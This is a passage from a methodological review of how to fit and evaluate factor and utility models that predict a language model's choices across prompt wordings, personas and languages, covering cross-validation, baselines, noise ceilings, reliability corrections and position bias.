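To choose k, Owen and Perry divide the rows and the columns into groups and withhold each combination of a row group and a column group in turn. They add up the squared prediction errors for each candidate k and choose the k with the smallest total. Near-duplicate contexts belong in the same row group. A factor that appears only in that group is then missing from D whenever the group is withheld, so the chosen k may be smaller than the number of factors in the full table. This is reasonable if the aim is to predict choices in new kinds of contexts.

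Owen and Perry tested the method on simulated tables with known factors and random noise. In tables of 50 rows and 40 columns with ten equally strong factors, an older form of cross-validation usually chose about twenty factors, the maximum it could choose. Withholding one row and one column at a time led to slightly more factors than the best number.

They then simulated tables of 1,000 rows and 1,000 columns, with two patterns of factors, three signal strengths and ten repetitions of each combination. Withholding half the rows and half the columns achieved the lowest possible error in all 60 tables. Withholding smaller blocks tended to result in too many factors, and withholding larger blocks in too few. In one setting, the tables had 50 real factors, each so weak relative to the noise that the best prediction used none of them. Withholding a fifth of the rows and columns resulted in an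 average of 42.6 factors, while withholding half resulted in zero. The best number of factors for prediction can therefore be well below the real number.

In Owen and Perry's theory, if the noise in each entry has a standard deviation of 1, a factor is strong enough only if the squares of its contributions add up to more than the square root of the number of entries. This means a typical contribution of about 0.11 per utility for 12 contexts and 500 items, and about 0.20 for 12 contexts and 50 items. These are rough guides, because the theory assumes large tables and independent errors. Owen and Perry also expect mistakes in both directions to be more common in long, narrow tables, which most preference studies would produce because they have many items and few contexts. With five contexts, withholding half leaves two or three, so the test can detect at most two or three factors.

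A real dataset may need many factors even when one captures most of the mean square. In a table of 3,778 students' answers to 260 test questions, one factor captured about 60% of the mean square, but the number selected by bi-cross-validation was 14.

### How the method developed for test scores

In research on language models, this approach became established as a way to save money on tests of ability. Maia Polo, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *tinyBenchmarks*, estimated how a model would score on a large benchmark from its answers to a small part of it. They used item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing. The probability that model l answers question i correctly is

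P(correct) = σ(αi·θl − βi)

where θl describes the model's abilities, αi the abilities that the question requires, and βi its difficulty. The abilities correspond to a context's loadings, and the requirements to an item's scores.

For MMLU, an exam-style benchmark with about 14,000 questions, they had results for 395 models and used three quarters of them for fitting. They tried 2, 5, 10 and 15 dimensions and kept the number that predicted best on validation data. Each remaining model then answered 100 selected questions. They kept the question parameters fixed, estimated the model's abilities from those answers, and combined the resulting predictions with its weighted score on the 100 questions to estimate its score on the full benchmark. These estimates were off by about 2 percentage points on average, and with a random split of the models only one error exceeded 4 points. For models newer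 than any used in the fitting, the average error was 1.9 points.

They also tested the method on unseen prompt templates, using 15 templates and eight LLaMA models that had answered 750 questions about whether one statement follows from another. They fitted on half of the templates, tested on the other half, then swapped the halves. They concluded that a few answers were enough to estimate performance under a new template. This is the calibrated case, because the method uses answers obtained with the new template.

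PromptEval, by Maia Polo, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs*, estimates how a model's score varies across a large set of templates. Its formula is simpler:

P(correct) = σ(θ_template − β_question)

In PromptEval, the template's value can depend on features such as the number of line breaks or a numerical summary of its text. The PromptEval study covered 15 models on MMLU, with 100 templates in each of 57 subjects. The best and worst templates often differed by about 10 percentage points within a subject. PromptEval estimated the median score accurately from 200 answers per subject, which is two for each template and under 1% of the total. Estimating the best and worst scores took more answers. PromptEval's estimates were much more accurate than averages of each template's few answers, although the advantage shrank with only 20 templates.

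The features could in principle predict results for a template that no model had answered. The experiments don't test this, because every template contributes some answers. In PromptEval's formula, a template can make all questions easier or harder by the same amount, but it can't change their order of difficulty. If a context similarly raised the utility of every item equally, the change would cancel out in each forced choice. Predicting preferences across contexts therefore requires loadings that multiply the item scores, as in tinyBenchmarks.

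*Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory* (2026) uses loadings of this kind for prompt wordings in a model of the ratings that a language model gives to texts. Each text has one underlying quality, which is the same for all wordings, and each wording has its own slope and its own thresholds between ratings. The slope acts as a loading on a single factor. As long as it is positive, a different wording can exaggerate or blur the differences between texts but not reverse them.

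Later work on test scores has mostly improved accuracy or checked how much the statistical model contributes to it. *Zipbench* (2026) tested predictors on models stronger or weaker than those used to build the predictors. Its method had an average error of 3.1 percentage points, compared with 3.8 for tinyBenchmarks. *Random Is Almost Enough?* (2026) compared tinyBenchmarks with random samples of questions from TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Across sample sizes from 2% to 50%, the average error was 3.25 points for tinyBenchmarks and 3.88 for random samples, but at 50% the random samples were slightly more accurate.

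Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, apply a low-rank model to scores on whole benchmarks. They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks, which filled 23.3% of the model-by-benchmark table. They first merged near-identical versions of models and benchmarks to prevent leakage. Two factors gave the best predictions of hidden scores, and their final method had a median error of 4.6 points. They also predicted scores for 27 models using only data from before each model's release and five of that model's own scores. The median error was 4.83 points, so the predictions were almost as accurate for newly released models.

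These results are encouraging for the method, but test scores are a favourable case. A stronger model tends to do better on most questions, so one general factor explains much of the variation in scores. Preferences may have no such factor. tinyBenchmarks and PromptEval are also judged mainly on averages over many questions, where errors on single answers partly cancel out, whereas a preference test has to predict individual choices.

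### What accuracy leaves open about the factors

Even if a low-rank model predicts every choice correctly, its predictions don't establish what its factors mean, because many different sets of factors give identical predictions. In the earlier two-factor example, only saving a child scored on the first factor (2) and only receiving a car scored on the second (1), but correct predictions would not be enough to justify naming the factors kindness and greed.

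We can replace the two factors with their sum and difference without changing any utilities, as long as we adjust the loadings. The child scores 2 on both new factors, while the car scores 1 on the sum and −1 on the difference. The context that had loadings of 1 and 0.5 now needs 0.75 and 0.25 to give the same utilities, 2 for the child and 0.5 for the car. The villainous persona's loadings change from −1 and 0.5 to −0.25 and −0.75, and its utilities also stay the same. The new factors look more like a general liking for good things and a preference for children over cars. Because both descriptions predict the same choices, no number of correct predictions could decide between them.

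Eldagla and colleagues show that this holds for any reversible mixing of the factors, provided the loadings change to compensate. Mixing can give a single factor any degree of similarity to a named concept, so the researchers interpret only quantities that mixing can't change, such as a person's complete reward function. For preferences, the equivalent is the full set of utility differences within a context.

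If researchers need separate factors, they can add a rule, such as choosing the mixture in which each factor involves as few items as possible. The names they give the factors then depend partly on that rule. Requiring positive loadings would also narrow the options but would make reversed preferences harder to represent.

A quantity that does stay fixed can also be hard to name. Eldagla and colleagues used contrasting texts written by a language model to represent concepts such as confidence and repetition as directions in a reward model's internal space. When a different language model wrote the texts from the same instructions, the new direction for creativity had a similarity of 0.95 to the original, where 1 means identical, but the new direction for repetition had a similarity of −0.25.

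## How to score the predictions: baselines, noise ceilings and uncertainty

An accuracy of 88% in withheld contexts is hard to interpret on its own. It may be close to the best score any predictor could reach, or barely better than that of a predictor that ignores context. It may also come from so few contexts that another set would have given a very different figure.

### Accuracy, log loss and rank correlation

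*Thresholded accuracy* is the share of choices in which the model picked the item with the higher predicted probability. Mazeika and colleagues score their fitted utilities this way. *Log loss* is the average of minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to each actual answer. Lower is better, and predicting 50% every time gives 0.693. Confident mistakes raise the loss much more than hesitant ones. *Rank correlation* compares the order of the predicted utilities with the order of the utilities fitted in the withheld context, and ignores their size.

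These scores can disagree about which predictor is better. In the earlier one-factor example, the saved child, the repaired school, the burnt shop and the flooded town had factor scores of 2, 1, −1 and −2. Suppose the language model is almost indifferent in a withheld context, with a loading of 0.1, so the utilities there are 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2. A researcher without calibration choices might assume the average loading of 0.9, which gives the right order but makes every difference nine times too large. Another predictor, with utilities of 0.1, 0.2, −0.2 and −0.1, gives differences of about the right size but swaps the child with the school and the shop with the town.

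| Score over all six pairs | Average loading | Rival with swaps | Always 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation | 1.0 | 0.6 | none |
| Accuracy against the more frequent choice | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Accuracy against single answers | 56% | 54% | 50% |
| Log loss | 1.067 | 0.688 | 0.693 |

The average loading scores best on accuracy and rank correlation, but its log loss is much worse than that of a coin flip. It gives the child a 97% chance of being chosen over the flood, when the true figure is 60%. Accuracy is enough for testing predictions of which item the model usually picks, but testing predictions of how often the model picks it requires log loss.

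Lin (2026), in *Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, found a similar conflict in real data. Lin combined 11 language models with different instructions and answer formats to make 880 "raters", which scored 189 interviews for symptoms of depression. Typical versions of two models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, ranked the participants about equally well, with AUCs of 0.81 and 0.80. But at the standard threshold, the Qwen version would flag 24 people in 100 and the Mistral version would flag 80. AUC measures only ranking, so it can't detect a scale whose zero is in the wrong place. A position bias in a forced choice has much the same effect, because it doesn't change the order of the utilities.

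### Close calls

Even a perfect predictor would match only 56% of single answers in the example, because the model's answers vary so much. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on how many test pairs are close calls. A predictor that gets 97% of clear preferences and 60% of close calls right has an accuracy of about 90% if close calls make up a fifth of the test pairs, and about 75% if they make up three fifths.

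Adaptive selection, as Mazeika and colleagues use it, changes this mix, so a test set drawn from the resulting data would contain more close calls than a random sample of all pairs. Accuracy would look worse even with the same predictor. An optional last step of their procedure could raise accuracy instead, because it fills in some unqueried pairs with the fitted model's own confident predictions. Any of these in the test set would be nearly certain to count as correct. The simplest protection is to draw the test pairs at random before adaptive selection starts.

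Letting a model give a neutral answer when two options are close also changes the score. Mahajan and colleagues found a higher correlation between stated and revealed preferences when models could answer the stated questions neutrally, which removed weak comparisons. When models could also stay neutral in the revealed scenarios, the few remaining choices gave only a weak signal. Reporting accuracy separately for one-sided and nearly even pairs is therefore worthwhile, and *TASTE* (2026) recommends doing so for a dataset of designers' choices between AI-generated graphics.

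### Baselines for a factor model

The simplest baseline gives each item its average utility over the fitted contexts and uses the resulting ranking in every context. It should use the calibration choices, at least to set a position bias and an overall scale. Otherwise a factor model might have a lower log loss merely because it can adjust how close its predicted probabilities are to 0 or 1.

Another baseline reuses the utilities of whichever fitted context best predicts the calibration choices. For the villainous persona, the plain prompt's utilities would predict its choices poorly, but those from a near-duplicate context, such as a second villain, might predict them as well as any set of factors.

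A predictor can also use only a numerical summary of each item's description, with no information about the context. It can learn, for example, that models prefer saved lives to household goods. This text-only baseline, which Gilg and colleagues include, matters most for new items.

*How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) uses similar baselines to test whether a persona's effects carry over from one language model to another. It rescales the effects estimated on the first model with one or two fitted parameters, then compares the result with refitting the effects for the new model. Refitting is also a useful reference point when predicting choices in withheld contexts, because it shows how much accuracy the researcher loses by reusing old factors.

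### The share of achievable improvement

A baseline and a noise ceiling together put a score in proportion:

share of achievable improvement = (model − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

If the baseline scores 0.80, the factor model scores 0.88 and the noise ceiling is 0.92, the factor model has achieved 0.08 / 0.12, or two thirds, of the possible improvement over the baseline.

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) proposed this ratio for economic theories in *Measuring the Completeness of Theories*. They wrote it in terms of errors and called it completeness. In their tests, Cumulative Prospect Theory, which predicts how people value lotteries, was 95% complete despite a mean squared error of 67.38, because nearly all of that error was noise that no theory using the same information could have removed. Their best model of how people imitate random sequences was only 24% complete.

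The share is sensitive to both reference points. In the example, lowering the ceiling to 0.90 raises the share to 0.80, and a stronger baseline that scores 0.86 lowers it to 0.33. Fudenberg and colleagues also found that the same model's completeness changed with the set of test cases. A study should therefore report the three underlying scores along with the share.

A model can reach a high share just because it is flexible. *Comparing the Empirical Content of Economic Theories* (2026) notes that the usual measure scores only a theory's best-fitting version, and proposes one that also penalises the theory for the other predictions it allows. *How Flexible is that Functional Form?* (2020) reports completeness alongside a measure of how much conceivable behaviour a model rules out. For withheld contexts, choosing the loadings that best fit the test choices would be the equivalent mistake.

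### The noise ceiling from repeated runs

If a model picks the car over the money in 80% of runs, the best prediction for a single run is the car, which will be right 80% of the time. The ceiling for accuracy on single answers is therefore the share of runs in which the model picks its more common choice, averaged over the test pairs. For three pairs that split 95–5, 80–20 and 55–45, the ceiling is 77%. The best possible log loss comes from predicting the true shares exactly, and would be 0.685 in the four-item example.

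If researchers use the majority item's share of the answers in a few runs as the accuracy ceiling, the ceiling tends to be too high. When a model chooses at random between two items, the more frequent item in ten runs gets 62% of the answers on average, although no predictor could beat 50%. Researchers can avoid this by finding the majority item in half of the runs and counting how often the other half agrees with it. That estimate tends to be slightly too low, because the majority item in five answers is sometimes not the one the model chooses more often overall.

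*TASTE* gives two ceilings for predicting choices by panels of five designers. The first is 74.1%, the average share of the panel that chose the more popular option. Five people voting at random would average 69% on this measure, so much of the agreement could be chance. The second is 76.7%, calculated by counting pairs with split votes as coin flips and all other pairs as fully predictable. *TASTE* treats any accuracy above 78% on this data as suspect, most likely a sign of leakage or mislabelled answers.

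The ceiling for a correlation depends on *reliability*, the share of the measured differences between items that would reappear in a new set of runs. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) estimates reliability by splitting survey respondents into halves and correlating the two sets of averages, and it also splits repeated answers from language models. For preferences, a researcher would fit utilities separately to each half of the runs. If the two sets of utilities correlate at r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 2r / (1 + r) for all the runs together. A correlation of 0.80 between halves means a reliability of 0.89. The ceiling is the square root of that, 0.94, because even the model's true utilities would correlate only that well with the noisy estimates.

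Repeating one prompt measures only the variation between runs of that prompt. Li and Ni (2026), in *Measured or Real?*, scored language models with a method that gives identical answers every time, so rerunning the same prompt would have given a noise ceiling of 100%. They instead used different instruction wordings and option orders as the repeats. Those repeats would be wrong for a test of prediction across wordings, because the noise estimate would include the differences the factor model is supposed to predict.

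### Correcting a correlation for unreliable measures

Noise also weakens the correlation between two measures, such as utilities from two contexts. The standard correction, which Charles Spearman published in 1904, is

corrected r = r / √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

With an observed correlation of 0.30 and reliabilities of 0.9 and 0.5, the corrected correlation is 0.30 / √(0.9 × 0.5), or about 0.45. This estimates how strongly the two sets of utilities would correlate if the researcher had unlimited answers. It helps to distinguish a real difference in preferences from measurement noise, but no predictor achieved 0.45, so the corrected value doesn't replace a held-out score.

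The correction can produce impossible correlations when a reliability is low or poorly estimated. If the second reliability in the example were 0.05, the corrected correlation would be 1.41. Li and Ni corrected the correlation between two measures of how hard images are for a neural network to learn. They did this separately in each of 100 image classes, with about 500 images per class and two training runs, and got values beyond ±1 in 70 classes. They prove that the expected squared error is still infinite when the reliabilities are estimated from separate runs, because an estimated reliability can be arbitrarily close to zero.

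One proposed rule is to correct the correlation only if both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then to divide by the upper ends of their confidence ranges. In simulations with 50 units, three repeats and reliabilities of 0.2, this rule left the correlation uncorrected 87% of the time. With 500 units, it more than halved the squared error. A study of 50 items with noisy utilities should therefore probably report the uncorrected correlation, while a study of 500 items has more to gain from the correction.

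The formula also assumes that the errors in the two measures are independent. In one of Li and Ni's simulations, a correlation of 0.3 between the errors added 0.15 to the estimate. The same could happen if a researcher fitted two sets of utilities to overlapping answers. The formula can't remove a bias that recurs in every run either, because such a bias makes a measure look more reliable.

### Position bias and position lock

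If a model answers "B" to every question, its choices are perfectly predictable but contain no information about the items. Its repeated runs always agree, so the noise ceiling for any fixed order is 100%, and a predictor that always guesses "B" reaches it. If the test shows each pair in only one order and the better items come second more often, the predictor may even seem to have learned sensible preferences. A preference study should therefore test every pair in both orders and compare its predictor with a baseline that uses only the items' positions.

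Averaging over both option orders makes a model that always answers "B" look indifferent. *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* measures how often this happens. Nine models answered each of 18 dilemmas 40 times, 20 times in each order. A dilemma counts as *position-locked* if the model's more frequent letter stays the same when the options swap places. The study also calculates how one-sided each model's choices are after averaging, from 0 for an even split on every dilemma to 1 for unanimous choices.

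| Model | Locked dilemmas | One-sidedness |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 18 of 18 | 0.06 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 11 of 18 | 0.34 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 9 of 18 | 0.48 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0 of 18 | 0.95 |

Across the nine models, the two measures had a correlation of −0.986. As noted in the study, this largely follows from how the measures are defined, because a locked dilemma averages out to nearly 50–50. A model that picked at random would seem locked on about six of the 18 dilemmas, so the result for Sonnet is inconclusive.

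Running the same models in different setups gives better evidence. Opus was locked on 61% of dilemmas in Anthropic's command-line client, 39% through the programming interface, and 22% with reasoning switched off. DeepSeek's locked share fell from 100% to 22% in a setup that allowed it to reason, and its one-sidedness rose from 0.06 to 0.63. The apparent indifference depended on the setup, which counts against Mazeika and colleagues' view that models express indifference through order effects. Their finding that averaging improves held-out accuracy doesn't show that the models are indifferent, because 50–50 is a sensible prediction for a locked pair whatever the cause. The answers given with reasoning aren't necessarily the model's true preferences either, and the study doesn't treat them as such.

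In a factor model, a fully locked context would have loadings near zero on every factor, as if the model had no preferences. Two contexts could then appear to differ in preferences when they differ only in the client or the reasoning setting. Reporting the share of locked pairs in each context, and the score with and without them, would reveal such cases. Researchers also need to check how their software extracts answers. On one dilemma, 26 of Claude Haiku 4.5's 40 responses were refusals or hedges, but a loose rule still extracted a letter from them, which made the dilemma look locked.

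### Contexts are the sample

If the claim is about new contexts, the relevant sample size is the number of withheld contexts. Suppose a factor model's accuracy averages 85% across 12 unrelated contexts, with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points between contexts and 5,000 test choices in each. The 95% interval is about ±5 points when the contexts are treated as the sample, but only about ±0.3 points when all 60,000 choices are treated as independent. Asking another 5,000 questions in each context would hardly narrow the ±5-point interval.

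*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) similarly distinguishes noise due to a model's varying answers to one question from noise due to the choice of questions. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) adds variation between prompt wordings. It also notes that averaging within one design can't remove the effects of choices that the design holds fixed, such as temperature or scoring method.

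A practical way to get an interval is to resample whole contexts, keeping near-duplicates together, and recalculate the score each time. If the claim also covers new items, the researcher should resample items too. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* resamples both questions and identities in some of its tests. The researcher should resample the difference between the factor model and the baseline within each context, because some contexts are harder for every predictor.

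An average over contexts can also hide a reversal. Li and Ni compared two language models on science questions. Qwen2-1.5B trailed Llama-3.2-3B by 3.8 percentage points when the prompt contained no solved examples and led by 16.6 points when it contained two. Qwen leads by 6.4 points on average, even though it trailed without examples. A factor model that beats its baseline on average may likewise lose to it for every persona, so the results should include the scores for each type of context.

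### Separating items from contexts

Generalizability theory divides the variation in a set of measurements among its sources. Applied to one model's utilities, it separates differences between items that hold in every context (item variance), changes in those differences between contexts (item-by-context variance), and noise between runs. Repeated runs are needed to distinguish a real change of preference from a random fluctuation. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) applies this principle to people's survey answers, counting a person's unusual response to an item as signal only to the extent that it recurs on a second occasion.

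With C contexts and R runs in each, the generalizability coefficient is

G = V_item / (V_item + V_item×context / C + V_noise / (C × R))

where each V is a variance. G estimates how much of the variation in the average ranking would carry over to a new set of contexts and runs. More runs shrink only the noise term. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, illustrates the difference with simulated ratings of texts. Repeated runs of one setup agreed at 0.93, but G for a single run was only 0.74 once other prompts and other models counted as equally acceptable.

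*How much of a measured AI preference is the model* (Hung, 2026) applied the method to AI preferences. Eight models rated 15 outcomes, such as shutdown or free time, through five instruments, with five repeats of each. The instruments were a forced choice, a prediction of the model's own forced choice, a question about exchange rates, and two tests of how much of an outcome a model would accept in return for points. Three models, including Claude, gave too few usable answers for the main analysis.

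Hung studied how preferences differ between models, so the model-specific variance that is stable across instruments replaces V_item. It was 0.028, compared with 0.196 for the model-specific variance that changed with the instrument and 0.328 for noise. The instrument-dependent part therefore made up 87.6% of the model-specific variance, excluding noise. In simulated data with no instrument effect, that share averaged 27.8%. G was 0.348 for the full design and 0.051 for one instrument used once. Doubling the repeats would raise G for the full design only to 0.378, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.516. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments.

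These instruments differ far more than paraphrases do, so the result probably overstates the effect of rewording a forced choice. The forced choice had a correlation of 0.99 with the self-prediction but −0.29 with one of the points tests. The estimate of 38 is also very rough because there are so few instruments and some of them are nearly identical.

Predictions can succeed even when G is low, because G counts every change between contexts as error, including changes that follow a pattern. In the earlier table with a plain prompt, a reworded prompt and a villainous persona, the items' averages account for only 30% of the variation in utilities. The other 70% is item-by-context variation, and a single factor explains all of it.

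## Prediction across prompt wordings and languages

No published study appears to have fitted a utility or factor model to a language model's choices in some prompt wordings or languages and then scored its predictions in withheld wordings or languages. Most of the available evidence compares choices across wordings or languages, which suggests how often such predictions might be wrong but doesn't test them directly.

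Studies that score predictions of preferences withhold something other than prompt wordings or languages. Zhou and Ackerman withheld pairs of items, with average accuracy ranging from 92.1% for policies to 98.6% for religions, and Gilg and colleagues withheld task topics. Huang and Liu (*When Every Choice Is Correct*, 2026) withheld wordings, but they predicted the effect of an edit to the model instead of a preference.

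Researchers asked Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, for a number between 1 and 30 using eighteen different wordings. Increasing the activation of one neuron changed the probabilities of the thirty numbers. To predict the change for each wording, they took the median change across the other seventeen and applied it to the model's original probabilities under that wording. The error was 89.0% smaller overall than if they had assumed no change, and it was smaller for every wording. But in one case the increased activation switched the model's answer from 17 to 15, which the method failed to predict.

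The calculation starts from the original probabilities in the withheld wording, which a test of preferences would have to predict. Huang and Liu also did the calculation after collecting the data, and their wordings are closely related. Still, the missed switch shows how a small error in the predicted probabilities can lead to the wrong predicted choice when the options are almost equally likely.

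### Separately fitted utilities in seven languages

Mazeika and colleagues checked whether fitted utilities survive many kinds of changes to the prompt. They tested GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini, varying one aspect at a time:

- the language: English, Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian or Spanish
- the syntax, through capitalisation, punctuation, spacing and typing errors
- the question, for example "Which option do you prefer?" or "Which of these choices would you select?"
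- the option labels, such as A and B, Red and Blue, or One and Two
- the preceding text, which was either absent or a log of software engineering work.

They fitted a separate set of utilities for each version and calculated the correlation between each pair of sets. They present the results as heatmaps and describe the agreement as high in all five checks. They also generated random utilities to show that arbitrary rankings don't correlate highly, but this is a weak baseline because almost any two sensible rankings would correlate more highly than random ones.

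Like the correlations that Trhlik and colleagues calculated, these compare utilities fitted in full and don't test predictions. A high correlation also leaves room for many wrong predictions. If the utilities in two languages follow a joint normal distribution with correlation r, the share of item pairs that both languages rank in the same order is

1/2 + arcsin(r) / π

At r = 0.95 this gives 90%, so the English ranking would mispredict one pair in ten in the other language. At r = 0.99 it would still mispredict about one in 22. Some of these reversals would come from noise in the fitted utilities, and most would involve pairs where the model's preference is weak in any language.

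A held-out test could use the same kind of data. The researcher would fit a model on six languages, predict the choices in the seventh and repeat this for each language, perhaps withholding French and Spanish together because they are related. The researcher could then compare the model's accuracy on individual choices, including close calls, with the accuracy of the average ranking from the other languages. If the correlations are as high as Mazeika and colleagues suggest, that average would probably predict most choices, and factors would add little. Factors would help if a group of items, such as outcomes for one country, moved up or down together in the rankings for some languages.

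Mazeika and colleagues also used software logs to test whether a long, irrelevant text changes preferences. They placed part of a code base, a description of a problem and the model's attempt to fix it before the usual question. They revealed this material in ten steps and tracked the utilities of seven randomly chosen items. For GPT-4o-mini, the lines fitted through these utilities had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, which they describe as minimal drift.

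That description may be too favorable. If the slopes are per step, the two items with the most extreme slopes moved apart by 0.13 per step, or about 1.2 over nine steps. If two items started level, each with a spread of 0.7, that change would raise the chance of choosing the rising item from 50% to 88%. With only seven items, some of the drift could be noise, but a correlation over 500 items could easily stay high despite a real change of this size.

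### How often a new template changes the answer

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, directly counted how often models changed their answers when the prompt template changed. They used survey questions with two to five possible answers, keeping only those on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. Three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions, answered the questions in five templates. For each template, Liu and colleagues calculated how often a model's answers differed from its answers under each of the other four, then averaged the four rates.

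| Template | Answers that differ, lowest and highest of three models |
|---|---|
| Reference, with numbered options | 36% to 39% |
| Asks for the model's own view | 29% to 38% |
| Letters instead of numbers | 34% to 45% |
| States that there is no right answer | 28% to 41% |
| Options in reverse order | 47% to 51% |

Reversing the options had the largest effect, but the other changes mattered too. The averages imply that two of the four templates without the reversal disagreed on 26% to 35% of questions, depending on the model, so copying a model's answers from one template to another would mispredict more than a quarter of them. These are unfavourable conditions, because the models are small and the questions divide people. Mazeika and colleagues found that larger models were more consistent across variations of the same comparison.

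Liu and colleagues also trained models on mixtures of two groups' typical answers. Under the reference template, the trained models leaned towards the group that supplied more of the training answers. When the options appeared in reverse order, this relationship usually reversed. The models had apparently learned, at least in part, to prefer certain option numbers rather than the opinions attached to them. A utility model fitted only to choices in the original order could have reproduced those choices but predicted the opposite of what the models chose in the reversed template.

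Wording had less influence in *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026), which studied the preferences that nine open-weight models generated for air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The results depended more on the model than on the wording. A model's choices in one wording are therefore probably a better guide to its choices in another than a different model's choices would be. This supports fitting utilities separately for each model, but it doesn't establish how accurate the predictions would be.

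Accuracy also depends on which templates count as versions of the same question. Kishore argues that a paraphrase that adds a criterion is a different instrument, not just a different prompt. If the original question asked only for an answer, asking for the model's own view is arguably a change of this kind. Researchers should decide which rewordings are acceptable before they see the prediction results, since they could otherwise exclude the rewordings that are hard to predict.

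### English and Russian in GYROval

Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) tested a larger set of models in two languages with *GYROval*, a benchmark of 224 short scenarios, each with two acceptable courses of action. Half the scenarios contrast obedience with personal freedom (termed "emancipative values"), and half contrast religious with secular values. A model's score on each scale is the share of its answers that favour the emancipative or secular option. Twenty models answered in English, and eleven of them also answered in Russian and at a second temperature.

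The table shows how similarly the models ranked under different conditions. The ceilings, in brackets, are the correlations to expect if the models' rankings were perfectly stable. They are below 1 for roles and themes because each role and theme has its own scenarios.

| What changed | Rank correlation, emancipative scale | Rank correlation, secular scale | Change in scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.97 (1.00) | 0.99 (1.00) | No significant change |
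| English to Russian | 0.90 (1.00) | 0.79 (1.00) | 0.03 to 0.04 per model on average |
| Theme of the scenario | 0.59 (0.69) | 0.41 (0.44) | 0.21 between the extreme themes |
| Role of the model | 0.65 (0.80) | 0.35 (0.56) | 0.22 between the extreme roles |

The temperature result agrees with Mazeika and colleagues, whose average utilities correlated above 0.99 across temperatures. Didenko and colleagues found that using Russian instead of English raised the emancipative scores of ten of the eleven models. The largest change on either scale was 0.071, for DeepSeek v3.2 on the secular scale, while repeated runs in one language differed by at most 0.0013. But when they treated the scenarios as the sample, none of the 22 changes remained significant after correction for multiple tests, so the shifts, though real for these scenarios, may not carry over to new ones.

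These results describe how models rank against each other, not how items rank within a model, and a model's score can stay the same while many of its choices change. Suppose that when the language changes from English to Russian, a model switches to the emancipative option in ten of the 112 scenarios on that scale and away from it in ten others. Its score would be the same in both languages, but using its English answers to predict its Russian ones would produce twenty errors. Didenko and colleagues released the scenarios without the models' responses, so other researchers would have to run the models again to count such switches.

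They do report how often individual choices agreed with and without reasoning. Five models answered the same scenarios in both modes, and their choices matched in 90% to 97% of cases. Copying the answers given without reasoning would therefore have predicted those given with it at that accuracy. This is encouraging, although it covers only scenarios the models had already answered in the other mode.

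The order of the options may make the scores look more stable than they are. The main runs always used the same order, and the emancipative or secular option came second in 129 of the 141 scenarios that an automatic check could classify. A model that tends to pick the second option would score high in both languages regardless of its values. Didenko and colleagues ran a pilot that found no substantial order effects, but their records don't include its sample size, models or effect sizes. They used only one prompt template, so GYROval provides no evidence about how rewording the prompt affects the scores.

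Translation can change a scenario's content as well as its language. On average, the Russian scenarios have 89% as many words as the English ones, but one has only 31%. If a translation leaves out a relevant detail, the model may be choosing between different items, and a change in its answer would be weak evidence of how language affects its preferences.

### Whether scenarios make preferences more stable

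GYROval's small language effect contrasts with the results of an earlier study by the same group. In 2025, they tested six models in five languages and found that a model's answers often varied more between languages than different models' answers varied within one language. Didenko and colleagues attribute the contrast mainly to question format. They think the earlier study's single attitude questions made models more sensitive to language than GYROval's scenarios do.

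The two studies can't establish this, since they also differ in their questions, models, number of languages and theory of values. Even the difference in format is unclear, because Didenko and colleagues describe the earlier items as single attitude prompts in one place and as brief situational scenarios with two options in another.

Other studies give the explanation mixed support. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) measured how much answers varied across five wordings of each task. The coefficient of variation (the standard deviation as a share of the mean) was 9.3% for a values questionnaire and 2.5% for decisions in scenarios. These wording results fit the explanation. But the questionnaire profiles correlated at 0.954 or higher across languages, and Mazeika and colleagues found strong agreement between languages for one-sentence outcomes with no scenario.

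Scenarios can also produce unstable choices. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, each of the 18 dilemmas describes a specific decision, with two options of similar length and framing. The probability of choosing a given option differed between Korean and English by about 0.20 on average, and the averages for individual models ranged from 0.15 to 0.26. Each probability comes from 40 answers, so chance alone would produce an average difference of at most about 0.09. *One Model, Many Morals* reports that models usually matched human moral judgments best in English, even when those judgments came from native speakers of the language being tested.

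The 0.20 is the average size of the movement in a single dilemma, regardless of direction. GYROval's shifts of 0.03 to 0.04 are changes in a model's average over 112 scenarios, where movements in opposite directions cancel out, so they are compatible with large changes in individual choices. If every scenario moved by 0.20 in a random direction, the average would typically shift by only about 0.015.

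Whether a model's answers change may depend more on how evenly matched the options are than on the format. Answers changed often in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, which uses dilemmas that no rule settles, and in Liu and colleagues' study, which uses questions that divide the public. By contrast, Mazeika and colleagues' list contains many pairs that a model would rank the same way in almost any context.

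An experiment could separate the two explanations by presenting each trade-off both as a single attitude question and as a scenario. The researcher would match the two formats so that the model's English answers split about as evenly between the options in one as in the other. If English answers then predicted answers in other languages better for scenarios than for attitude questions, the format would probably explain the difference.

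### Stable rankings and shifting levels

A prompt's language or wording can change the level of a model's scores without changing their order. In generalizability theory, relative error includes only variation that affects the rank order, as Kishore explains, while absolute error also includes shifts that raise or lower all scores together.

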